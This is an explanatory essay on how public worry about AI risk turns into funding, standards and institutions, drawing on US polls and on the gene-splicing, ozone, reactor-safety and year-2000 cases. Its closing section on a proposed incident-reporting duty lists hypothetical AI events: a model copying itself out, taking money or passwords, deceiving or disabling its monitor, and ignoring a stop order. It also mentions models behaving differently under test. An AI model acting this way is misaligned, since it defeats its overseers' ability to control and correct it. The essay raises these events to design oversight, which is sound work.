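# Turning public concern about AI risk into research, standards and institutions

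## Public concern about AI and what it means to turn it into work

Artificial intelligence (AI) means computer systems that do tasks that would otherwise require human thought, such as writing a letter, finding a fault in a program or recognising a face. General-purpose AI systems became everyday tools after the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and worry about them has spread along with their use. Some of the worry is about immediate harms, which people can already see or expect soon, such as job loss, harm to children, bias or fraud. Some is about existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the extinction risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and hundreds of researchers and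 company leaders signed it.

Reducing any of these risks takes work that somebody has to pay for. Researchers have to find out how to make AI systems reliable and how to test them. Engineers and officials have to write standards, which are agreed written specifications of how to do or test something and are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. Several governments have set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that study and test advanced AI systems and need budgets and staff. Public concern, the share of people who say when asked that they worry about a risk, does not produce any of this by itself. Conversion is the step from concern to a lasting result: a budget, a staffed body, a published method, a standard or an enforceable duty.

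### What people say when asked

Much of the recent polling comes from the United States. Ipsos polled registered voters for Reuters over six days in early October 2026. According to Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*, 62% said AI could get out of control and put humankind's future at risk (Reuters paraphrases the question). More voters saw AI as a threat to American workers (84%) than said the same of competition from foreign workers (74%), large corporations (73%) or illegal immigration (60%). 57% thought the Trump administration was taking AI's risks too lightly or ignoring them.

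The 62% is close to earlier results. In May 2023, six months after ChatGPT appeared, 61% of Americans told Ipsos that AI could threaten civilisation, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). When Ipsos asked again in August 2025, 58% of adults feared for the future of humankind and 20% did not, according to the trade magazine Government Technology. Among voters alone, Reuters puts the August 2025 share at roughly the October 2026 level, so the difference between 58% and 62% is little evidence of a change over time. The August 2025 poll surveyed 4,446 adults, with a margin of error of 1.5 points, and 67% of them expected AI to have consequences that people could not control, according to Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025).

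The share of Americans who think AI is developing too fast was almost the same before and after the warnings and alarms of September 2026. In a poll taken just after those events by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, 64% said "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. In February, 63% had already said "too quickly", according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). Pew counted 16% as not sure, while the three AP-NORC answers add up to 99% and leave almost no room for the undecided, which probably explains why "about right" and "too slow" were both higher in the later poll.

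Pew has the longest series. Since 2021 it has asked Americans whether the "increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned was 37% in November 2021, 38% in December 2022, 52% in the summer of 2023, 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025 (Pew Research Center, 2025). *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports 52% again in June 2026, with 9% more excited. The 2021 question used slightly different wording, "artificial intelligence computer programs", but Pew treats it as part of the same trend. This general concern rose sharply in the months after ChatGPT's release and has stayed within two points of that level for three years. Since then, the share of adults under 30 who are more concerned has risen to 55%, catching up with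 older adults, and the share of all adults who expect AI to mean fewer jobs over the next two decades has risen from 64% in 2024 to 71%.

In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, published by Our World in Data, a site for research on global problems, Roser (2026) compared five surveys from 2026 on attitudes to AI. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five. Wording affected the results, mostly through the middle option, which 37% chose when Pew offered it. Roser included only surveys with probability samples, where the pollster picks people at random, and left out opt-in panels, which anyone can join. He distrusts these panels because 20% of Americans under 30 in one opt-in poll agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3% when Pew put the same question to a random sample.

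The direction of public opinion is therefore clear, but the share of people who are concerned, above all about existential risk, depends heavily on the question. Roser also cites a September 2026 poll in which Quinnipiac University asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" In response, 38% answered very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, and he concludes that 73% of Americans believe there is a risk. That slightly overstates the result, because "could potentially" sets a low bar and "somewhat" is the answer of a person who has not thought about the matter much. When ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked in October how high various risks were, 33% called human extinction a "high risk", according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Far more said the same of hacking (73%),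 job losses (65%), people losing the ability to decide things without AI (62%) and economic inequality (54%).

The reported level of concern depends as much on the cut-off as on the question's wording, so two accurate summaries of the same answers can differ. In Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans*, a poll of 1,509 adults from the summer of 2025, 41% were very or extremely concerned about AI dominating humans, and 69% were at least somewhat concerned.

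Some people who work on AI safety have repeated a claim that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. They credit the Seismic Foundation, a group that studies how to engage the public on AI risk. But in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) cite the foundation's 2025 report and a 2023 British government survey as showing that concern held steady at around 60%. Trippenbach and Scala both work at Seismic, and they had good reason to report a collapse if there had been one, because it would have supported their argument that years of warnings about extinction have failed to stir the public.

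Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland) in June 2025. A single survey cannot show a two-year fall, so the 67% presumably comes from an earlier poll with its own question. Counting the "somewhat concerned" in one year but not the next could also produce a drop from the high sixties to the high thirties, though this is a guess. Other polls don't show a fall. Over roughly the same two years, the share of American voters extremely or very worried about AI rose seven points to 63%, according to Fox News, and the Reuters and Pew series barely moved. Those polls are American, so they cannot rule out a decline in Europe. The steady 60% is the better-supported figure, and the halving is not reliable evidence of a trend.

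### Concern, salience and mobilisation

Telling a pollster that AI is worrying takes a few seconds and commits the respondent to nothing. Salience, by contrast, is how high an issue ranks among the problems people name or vote on. Mobilisation is when people do something that requires effort, such as signing a petition, writing to a representative or attending a meeting.

In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 62% of registered voters feared that AI would escape human control. In the same week, Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) reported that 44% of registered voters called AI "very important" to their vote for Congress, which put it eleventh of sixteen issues, far behind the economy at 84%. Even 44% overstates how many voters gave this fear that much weight, because it includes people who care about AI for other reasons, such as electricity bills,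 and voters could call all sixteen issues very important.

AI falls further down the list of public concerns when people have to rank issues. In the Seismic survey, as Trippenbach and colleagues describe it, people put AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. When voters leaving the polls in November 2026 had to pick the most important issue from a list, the economy came first, followed by the state of democracy (CBS News, 2026). In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a spring survey of senior congressional staffers, 93% of respondents named inflation among the three issues they thought would matter most to voters, and 6% named AI and data centres. The survey measures what staffers believed months before the autumn's news, but staffers' beliefs about voters are a good part of what reaches members of Congress.

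PauseAI, a campaign group that warns of extinction, held its largest protest to date in London in February 2026, and around 300 people came. If some 60% of British adults worry about loss of control, that is more than 30 million people, and the protest drew about one in 100,000 of them. Comparing this with the American figures is rough, because the countries differ and marching takes far more effort than giving a signature or sending an email. But only a very large correction would close a gap of that size.

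People may still act on AI. In one small Pennsylvania town, a petition against a planned data centre, one of the large computing sites that AI runs on, gathered more than 1,800 signatures. Pew found that 61% of voters dislike leaders who support building such centres nearby, while 8% like them for it. People seem more willing to act against a nearby building than against a possible harm, and researchers have since tested this difference in message experiments.

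Salience also divides the parties more than concern does. In Pew's June survey, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI, a gap of seven points. AI was very important to the vote of 54% of those backing Democratic candidates and 34% of those backing Republicans, a gap of twenty. (The groups differ slightly: the first question covers all adults who identify with a party, and the second covers voters by candidate.) On climate policy, the same question split them 66% to 15%. Efforts to raise the salience of AI may raise it mainly on one side.

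### Why concern alone seldom changes policy

Americans have largely favoured more regulation of AI for some time. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, a national survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, found that 65% of respondents thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. Reuters noted that, as of October 2026, Congress had still not agreed on a law to set limits on the technology. Political scientists would find this gap between public opinion and legislation fairly ordinary, rather than peculiar to AI or the AI industry's lobbying.

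The best-known evidence comes from Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's 2014 paper *Testing Theories of American Politics*. They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a specific change in federal policy. For each change, they estimated support at the median income and at the 90th percentile, which represented the affluent. They also built an index of how many powerful interest groups were for or against the change, and checked whether the government made it within four years.

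The median citizen's opinion predicted whether a policy was adopted when considered alone, but not when the same statistical model included support from the affluent and from interest groups. In that model, moving support from the bottom of its scale to the top changed the predicted chance of adoption by 0.03 for the median citizen, 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups. Gilens and Page also found that policy tended strongly to stay the same. When about 80% of the public favoured a change, it happened only about 43% of the time. For AI, this figure may be more useful than the model's estimates, because most of what worried people want (testing bodies, legal duties, limits on development) would be a change.

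Critics have challenged the result for the effect of ordinary opinion. Median and affluent Americans want much the same things, so it is hard to separate their effects in a model. Omar Bashir showed in 2015, with simulated data, that a model of this kind can badly underestimate the influence of the median citizen. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reexamined the 1,779 questions and found that the middle and the affluent agreed on about 90% of them. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%, which does not look much like rule by the rich. Gilens and Page replied that people who get what they want only because richer people want it too are lucky, and have no control over the outcome.

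The two sides in that exchange disagree mainly about what "influence" means, which matters less here because both accept that large majorities often don't get the policies they want. A poll showing 65% or 80% support for a testing body or a safety standard is therefore weak evidence that anything will happen.

Paul Burstein reviewed the published studies in *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy* (2003) and concluded that opinion affects policy more when an issue is salient, and that it still has some effect after accounting for interest groups and elites. Trippenbach and colleagues make a similar point about issues the public ranks low, where elites and institutions mostly decide the outcome. Pepper Culpepper offered an explanation in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011). While a question stays technical and out of the news, companies' expertise and access to officials give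 them a lot of influence, because few others are paying attention and no politician expects to lose votes over it. The same access gives them less influence when voters start to watch.

Public attention to an issue doesn't guarantee that lawmakers will act on it. After a gunman killed twenty children at a school in Newtown, Connecticut, in December 2012, gun violence dominated American news and large majorities favoured wider background checks on gun buyers. In April 2013 the Senate voted 54 to 46 for the main proposal to widen them, short of the 60 votes it needed.

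In political science, a focusing event is a sudden, visible event that draws public and political attention to a problem, and a policy window is a short period in which a problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide. Newtown was a focusing event and a bill was ready, but there was too little political will, and the bill fell six votes short. John Kingdon's theory of policy windows, set out in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), explains why the same level of concern can produce a law one year and nothing the next. The theory fits AI rather well. Concern about AI has been roughly level since the summer of 2023, so changes in concern are a poor explanation for what governments and laboratories have done or failed to do about it since then.

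### Five tests of conversion

If concern is easy to express and attention is short, it helps to be strict about what counts as a result. Speeches, summits, open letters and promises can all be useful steps, but they can also leave nothing behind. Five questions separate the steps from the results: is there money, are there people, has anyone published a method or a finding, is there a duty that someone can enforce, and does the thing last after the attention that produced it fades?

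Funding counts once a body has committed it in an adopted budget or a signed grant. An announcement is weaker, because whoever made it can later shrink the sum, spread it over more years, or make it up from funds already promised for something else. The useful questions are how much money is involved, for how long, and how much of it is new.

Hiring should be measured separately from funding because money can sit unspent. Few people can test the most capable AI systems, and AI companies pay them well. A public body may have a director, a mandate and a healthy budget and still be unable to examine any AI systems, so its hiring should be measured by how many posts it has filled rather than how many are authorised.

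A published method or result, such as a test procedure, a set of measurements or a proof that some safeguard fails, is something that strangers can use, check and repeat. Unlike the other kinds of result, it survives the closure of the body that produced it. Publication can also do harm when a finding would help an attacker, so some of the work of testing bodies will rightly stay private, and outsiders will have to judge that work by other signs.

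An enforceable duty has three parts: someone who must do a stated thing, someone entitled to check or complain, and a consequence for failing. Around the start of October 2026, Nvidia, SpaceX, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google accepted a set of AI safety principles that includes working with independent auditors. According to Reuters, the agreement states no consequence for a company that does not comply. Nobody can therefore enforce it, though it may still change what the companies do, and lawmakers may later copy its wording.

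A result does not have to pass all four of these tests. A research grant imposes no duty on anybody, and a good standard may need no permanent staff. But every result has to survive. A testing body that loses its budget in its third year achieves very little, as does a legal duty that a later government repeals before it takes effect. Survival can be confirmed only after the news has moved on and a budget or an election has come round. Before then, one can look only for things that make it more likely: funding over several years, a basis in statute that takes a vote to undo, and users, companies or professionals who rely on the work enough to complain if it stops.

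## Earlier cases: gene splicing, the ozone layer, reactor safety and the year 2000 bug

Scientists warned about gene splicing and the ozone layer, a reactor core melted in Pennsylvania, and programmers noticed that dates in their software would fail in the year 2000. All four alarms led to funding, rules or new institutions, and enough time has passed to see which of these lasted. The danger proved very large in one case and close to nil in another, so the four cases also show how well the people who raised the alarms had judged it.

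### Gene splicing

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut up DNA, the molecule that carries genes, and to join pieces from different species into recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was working with DNA from a virus that can cause tumours. Robert Pollack, a biologist at the Cold Spring Harbor laboratory, worried that this DNA might get into *E. coli*, a laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg could not be sure that he and his staff were safe, so he paused the work, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. By the summer of 1973 other researchers had put a working gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*. Biologists at a conference that year asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the danger, and the academy turned to Berg.

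In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a 1974 letter to *Science*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to hold off on two types of experiment: giving bacteria new antibiotic resistance or toxins, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They also urged caution with animal DNA in general. They asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines, and they called for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile research would have to wait.

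The people who received the requests could grant them without a new law, and all of them did. Scientists kept to the moratorium, and NIH set up its committee in October 1974. In February 1975 some 150 scientists, along with lawyers and 16 journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed, though not unanimously, to resume the research with precautions that matched the estimated danger of each experiment. In June 1976, 23 months after the letter, NIH issued guidelines that followed this principle. Physical precautions ranged from good laboratory practice to airlocks, protective clothing and a shower before leaving. For some experiments researchers also had to use strains of *E. coli* so weak that, on average, only one bacterium in 100 million was expected to survive outside the laboratory.

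NIH could enforce the guidelines because it paid for most of the research and could withdraw its grants. Other federal agencies imposed the same rules on the researchers they funded, and most companies complied voluntarily, according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982). Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills to regulate the research, but none passed (National Library of Medicine, *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*).

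The guidelines lasted partly because NIH learned to loosen them. Donald Fredrickson, who ran NIH at the time, admits in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that he and others made mistakes. The molecular biologists who wrote the first version had not consulted experts on infection, who knew how unlikely the laboratory strain was to cause an epidemic. The rules also had no procedure for revision, so changes that were clearly necessary within six months took two and a half years. Later revisions were quicker. By July 1981 NIH had exempted research with the strain of *E. coli* that about 80% of studies used. In 1982, after some members had proposed a purely voluntary code, the committee voted 17 to 3 to keep the rules mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. The guidelines are still in force, although NIH published a draft replacement in August 2026, according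 to its *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*.

The feared organisms never appeared. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, concluded that the dangers were close to non-existent, but that people can reasonably prepare for a disaster they think unlikely. She found one clear benefit that did not depend on the danger being real. Researchers were entering the field without training in handling microbes, and they had to learn how because of Asilomar.

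Critics objected most strongly to who made the decisions. Erwin Chargaff, a prominent biochemist, thought NIH had a conflict of interest because it both funded and regulated the research. The organisers of Asilomar kept military uses and the genetic engineering of people off the agenda. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) recounts that Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, wrote to the participants that such decisions needed public participation. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, imposed a three-month moratorium of its own and set up a review board whose members included clerical workers, physicians and a former mayor.

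Many scientists expected such a board to stop the research. Instead it recommended precautions beyond the NIH guidelines, and the work went ahead. By 2024 ninety communities in the Boston area had rules on recombinant DNA. Scheffler argues that these rules helped the biotechnology industry, because investors and companies knew what a city would allow. Fredrickson accepted lay members on the NIH committee with reservations, but later came to support their inclusion because they eased the political tension. *Taking responsibility*, an essay carried by the Center for Genetics and Society, argues that scientists who govern themselves without the public protect their autonomy in the short run but breed distrust later. The Cambridge case supports at least the critics' claim that laypeople could handle the question.

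### The ozone layer

Manufacturers liked chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, because they react with almost nothing. In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published a paper in *Nature* about where these gases end up. Nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys them, so they drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂), loses it to a free oxygen atom (ClO + O → Cl + O₂) and can then react with ozone again. One chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules this way. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. That autumn the two chemists called for a ban on releasing CFCs.

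Manufacturers replied that the theory rested on models rather than measurements. DuPont, the largest producer, promised in newspaper advertisements in 1975 to stop production if reputable evidence showed a health hazard, and opposed regulation in the meantime. The objection served the manufacturers' interests, but the models were uncertain. As the chemistry in them changed, the National Academy of Sciences' estimate of the eventual loss of ozone went from about 7% in 1976 to 16.5% in 1979 and 2 to 4% in 1984. The United States banned most uses in spray cans in 1978, and a few other countries did the same, but other uses kept growing. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research and monitoring but did not require any cuts.

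Two months later Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by around 40% since the 1970s. No model had predicted anything like it. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, thirteen years after Molina and Rowland's paper.

Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the treaty's negotiators deliberately set the Antarctic ozone hole aside because nobody had yet proved what caused it. Research aircraft were still collecting the decisive measurements over Antarctica in the weeks around the signing. The hole must still have added pressure. The companies had also changed their position, and in 1986 DuPont said that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them.

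The first version of the Montreal Protocol required countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, which would not have saved the ozone layer. Its most useful provision requires governments to review the controls at least every four years, with advice from expert panels on the science, the environmental effects, and the available technology and its costs. After the first review, in 1990, governments agreed to phase out CFCs completely by 2000 and created a fund, which rich countries refill every three years, to pay poorer countries' costs of complying. In 1992 they moved the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996. Every member state of the United Nations has since ratified the protocol. The scientific panel's 2022 assessment reported that countries had phased out nearly 99% of the controlled substances, and it projected a return to 1980 ozone levels by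 about 2040 for most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica.

### Three Mile Island and the industry's own inspectors

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, warned in an internal memo that the same mistake at full power could damage the core, but the company did not pass the warning on to its other customers. On 28 March 1979 much the same sequence occurred at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. About half of the core melted, though very little radiation escaped.

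After the Three Mile Island accident, President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the mathematician who headed Dartmouth College. It reported in October 1979 and blamed people and organisations more than equipment. The commission wanted the regulator to set strict standards. It also told the industry to set and police "its own standards of excellence", because a plant that only meets the regulations is not necessarily safe.

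The industry had already started. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the accident, but its board members told the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that many of them had seen the need for it by April and May. Until then, they said, they had equated safety with compliance.

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO in 2010 as a possible model for oil companies and described how it influences utilities without legal authority. Roughly every two years, about 20 inspectors, many of them on loan from other utilities, spend two weeks at each plant, with weeks of analysis before and after. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year its president gathers the chief executives of all the utilities, 26 of them at the time, in a private room and reads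 out every plant's grade. An executive whose plant gets a 4 has to explain it to the others on the spot. A 5 triggers a shutdown, which last happened in the late 1980s.

Insurance adds a financial penalty. *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that INPO's reports went to a utility-sponsored mutual insurer that covers plant damage and the cost of replacement power. James Ellis, a former president of INPO, lists insurance rates among the reasons it works. In the opinion of Jack Devanney, who writes about nuclear power, a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. Under a federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, utilities also share the cost of a large accident at any reactor, so each stands to lose money from another's carelessness.

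Peer pressure took time to work. Some members challenged INPO in its first five years, and senior executives responded with a review that gave it more authority, according to slides from a talk at CSIS, a Washington research institute. Peer pressure also worked best when a regulator backed it. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where INPO had complained for years without much result. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators slept on duty. INPO's president then pressed the company's board to change the management, and the chief executive soon left.

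This candour depends on secrecy. INPO argued to GAO that utilities would become defensive if the public could read its reports. But GAO found about a dozen cases in two years in which the NRC had dropped a public safety notice because INPO had already told the industry privately. The NRC had also cut back one kind of special inspection in 1982, partly because INPO was doing similar ones. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1999), by the watchdog group POGO, accused the NRC of letting serious safety problems fester for nearly twenty years. This evidence suggests that a good private inspector can lead a public one to do less. It doesn't prove that INPO made plants less safe, and unplanned shutdowns became far rarer in the years after its founding. The oil spill commission likewise called self-policing a supplement to government oversight, never a substitute. INPO was still reviewing and monitoring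 plants in January 2026, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026).

### The year 2000 bug

To save memory, programmers had long stored years as two digits, so "00" could mean 1900 or 2000. In 2000 a program that subtracted birth years might calculate that a person born in 1960 was minus 60 years old. Robert Bemer, an American computer scientist, warned about this in the 1970s. Few organisations did much until the 1990s, when others took up the warning, among them Peter de Jager, a Canadian consultant who published *Doomsday 2000* in the magazine *Computerworld* in 1993. They asked organisations to do dull, specific work before a fixed deadline, listing their programs, correcting the dates and testing the result.

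The owners of the computers did most of the work, with governments urging them on. Stephen Horn, a member of the US Congress, gave federal agencies public letter grades on their progress from 1996. In February 1998 President Bill Clinton set up a council under John Koskinen to coordinate the work, and that October Congress passed a law to protect companies that shared information about the bug in good faith. In late 1999 the US Department of Commerce estimated the total American cost at about $100 billion, including more than $8 billion for the federal government. Gartner, a consultancy, had forecast a worldwide cost of $300 billion to $600 billion, but nobody has a reliable final figure.

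Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Computers that processed data from American spy satellites failed for several hours. In Sheffield, England, a hospital system that miscalculated mothers' ages produced wrong estimates of the risk of Down's syndrome for 154 pregnant women. Many smaller faults occurred, but no country lost its power grid, banks or telephones. The coordinating bodies closed within months, as their founders intended.

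People began arguing almost at once about whether the money spent on the year 2000 bug had been wasted. The economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) that much of it had, because countries and small businesses that had done little had no more trouble than those that had done a lot. He thought it would have been cheaper, for many systems, to wait and repair whatever broke. A special committee of the US Senate had taken the opposite view in its final report in 2000, subtitled *Crisis Averted*. Defenders of the spending point to the errors that engineers found and corrected in testing. They add that the countries that spent little depended less on computers and received corrected software from the same suppliers as everyone else.

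Quiggin's comparison is the best evidence on either side, and it is hard to reconcile with the predictions of general collapse. But it compares whole countries, so it cannot show that a large bank could have left its own programs unrepaired. Most likely, the essential repairs were worth making and a good part of the rest, perhaps a large part, was not.

### Why successful prevention can look like a false alarm

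A false alarm is a warning that is not followed by the predicted harm, whether or not the warning was reasonable. A warning that leads people to prevent the harm looks the same afterward, because in both cases the harm does not occur and money has been spent.

The more effective precautions are, the less the absence of harm reveals about whether they were necessary. Suppose that a hazard has prior probability *p* of being real, that a real hazard would certainly do harm if nobody acted, and that precautions would stop it with probability *q*. If no harm follows, the probability that the hazard was real is *pq* / (*pq* + 1 − *p*). If *p* is one half and the precautions were useless (*q* = 0), this probability is zero. If they were 90% effective, it is 47%, barely below the initial 50%.

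People can learn more if they measure something other than the final disaster. Few people call the ozone scare a false alarm. Scientists can measure chlorine in the stratosphere, which rose, peaked and fell as the chemistry predicted. In 2009, Paul Newman, an atmospheric scientist at NASA, and his colleagues reported that in their model of a world without controls on CFCs, two-thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065.

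Another way to learn how large a hazard is is to loosen the precautions step by step. NIH relaxed its rules on gene splicing and no epidemic followed, which is much better evidence that the hazard was small than the lack of an epidemic under strict rules would have been. Researchers also tested the danger directly. One team put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into laboratory *E. coli* and reported in 1979 that mice did not become infected when fed or injected with the living bacteria.

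Evidence of this kind is thinner for the other two cases. Unplanned reactor shutdowns fell, but the NRC tightened its rules in the same years, so INPO cannot account for all of the improvement. Companies had little reason to publish the year 2000 faults they fixed, and no agreed count exists. If testers had recorded how many serious failures they found and what each would have done, the dispute might have been much shorter. People who mistake a prevented harm for a false alarm may respond less to the next warning, which is called the cry-wolf effect.

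### The four cases and AI

| | Gene splicing | Ozone layer | Reactor safety | Year 2000 bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could outsiders check the problem? | Not at first | Yes, once monitoring improved | Yes, after the accident | Yes, by setting a clock forward |
| Who was ready to act? | NIH | No body with power over producers worldwide | The utilities, with the NRC behind them | Each computer's owner |
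| Who paid? | NIH, through research grants | Producers and users; a treaty fund from 1990 | The utilities | Owners, from their own budgets |
| Time from public alarm to result | 23 months | 13 years | 9 months | Over 4 years to a national council |
| In place in 2026? | Yes, much looser | Yes, much stricter | Yes | No, closed in 2000 |

The two fastest results came where an organisation already had power over the people who had to change. NIH controlled the researchers' grants, and the utilities answered to one another, an insurer and a regulator. The ozone hazard was far more serious and eventually easier to measure, but the response took thirteen years because no one could bind producers in many countries at once. Four cases cannot establish a rule, especially as all four warnings led to something, and a fair test would include warnings that led to nothing.

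AI has more in common with gene splicing than with the other three cases, because experts on gene splicing were also split over the danger. Experts on the year 2000 bug agreed that two-digit dates would fail but argued about how many systems mattered, and nobody disputed that a core had melted at Three Mile Island. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, signed the 1974 letter on gene splicing, soon changed his mind and voted against the statement that closed Asilomar. Grace, comparing the two fields in 2015, thought that gene splicing had more backing from eminent scientists than AI risk did, and that its dangers were more immediate. Both differences have since narrowed. Hundreds of researchers and company leaders signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and companies now test their own models for dangerous abilities. AI researchers' concern is serious, but they are still far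 from agreement. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 of them, which Grace also led, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question, and well over a third gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

The larger difference is that AI risk is harder to measure. Scientists could measure ozone from the ground, and an engineer could set a computer's clock to 2000 and watch what happened. Nobody can measure the chance that people will lose control of AI. Testers can record what a model does, including whether it helps with an attack or disobeys an instruction, but there is no agreed way to estimate the probability of catastrophe from those results. A model may also behave differently in a test and in use. Biologists could not measure the risk of gene splicing at first either, but they could settle much of the question through experiments with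 mice and bacteria that were no threat to anyone.

AI companies also raise most of their own money, so no funder has the hold over them that NIH had over biologists. INPO looks like a closer model because it also involved a small number of companies whose reputations depended on one another. But most American utilities in 1979 were regional monopolies that had little to lose by sharing what they knew, while AI companies compete for the same customers. Unlike American AI companies, the utilities also needed a federal licence to operate and had a mutual insurer.

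## Choosing what to ask for

Berg and his colleagues got what they wanted in 1974 partly because they asked people for specific things that those people could give. Someone who worries about AI usually starts with something vaguer, such as a fear that it will get out of control. Five steps turn such a worry into a request that somebody could grant or refuse.

1. State the failure. Describe the feared event precisely enough that two strangers would agree on whether it had happened.
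2. Name who has the power to act. This should be a person or body that could say yes, such as a legislator, the head of an agency, a research funder or a company's chief executive. "The government" is too vague, because no official will feel responsible.
3. Choose an instrument. Research money suits a problem that nobody knows how to solve. A testing body or a duty to report suits one that outsiders cannot see. A technical standard helps when good practice exists but many ignore it, and a pause or ban makes sense if no available precaution is good enough.
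4. Estimate the cost, including who would pay it and what they would have to give up.
5. Say how an outsider could tell that it had happened.

### From "AI could escape control" to a reporting duty

"AI could escape control" could mean anything from a program deleting the wrong files to human extinction. A company's engineers need a list of events they would recognise at the time. Four plausible ones are a model copying itself to a computer its developer does not control; obtaining money, passwords or computing power without authorisation; disabling or deceiving the software that monitors it; and carrying on after an authorised person tells it to stop. Each should count even if it does no harm, because the next one may. The accident at Three Mile Island, for example, followed a similar near miss at Davis-Besse.

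The choice of which events to record matters a lot. *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, recommended that national agencies require records of AI safety incidents. Its example was a facial recognition system that causes the arrest of an innocent person. In that case the victim is outside the company and can complain. If a model breaks out of a test environment inside a laboratory, there may be no victim and no outside witness, so a law built around the institute's example could miss it.

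In the United States, Congress could impose the duty nationally, and a state could impose it on companies that do business there. California imposed a similar duty on the developers of the largest models in 2025. Companies could also promise to report voluntarily, but nobody could enforce the promise. For example, someone could ask a member of Congress to require any company that trains a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models at the time) to report each of the four events to a named federal office within 72 hours of discovering it, even if the company uses the model only internally.

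A reporting duty suits this failure because only the companies can see it. Funding research would not reveal whether it was already happening, and a testing body sees models mostly in tests, where they may behave differently than they do in use.

By a rough estimate, the cost would be about $9 million a year. If ten companies each report 20 events a year, and each report takes one person two weeks, the reports would take 400 weeks of work, or between eight and nine working years. At $500,000 a year per person, the companies would pay a little over $4 million. A federal office of 20 people at $250,000 each would cost $5 million. These figures are guesses, but even a total ten times larger would stay under $100 million.

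The harm to candour is harder to estimate. A company that monitors its models closely will find more events than a careless one, and so look worse. If plaintiffs can use its reports in court, it has another reason not to monitor closely. In the same brief, the Future of Life Institute asked for strict liability, which makes a developer pay for harm without proof of fault. Strict liability conflicts with honest reporting unless the law limits how courts may use the reports. The nuclear utilities handled a similar problem by keeping INPO's reports secret, which left the public unable to check them.

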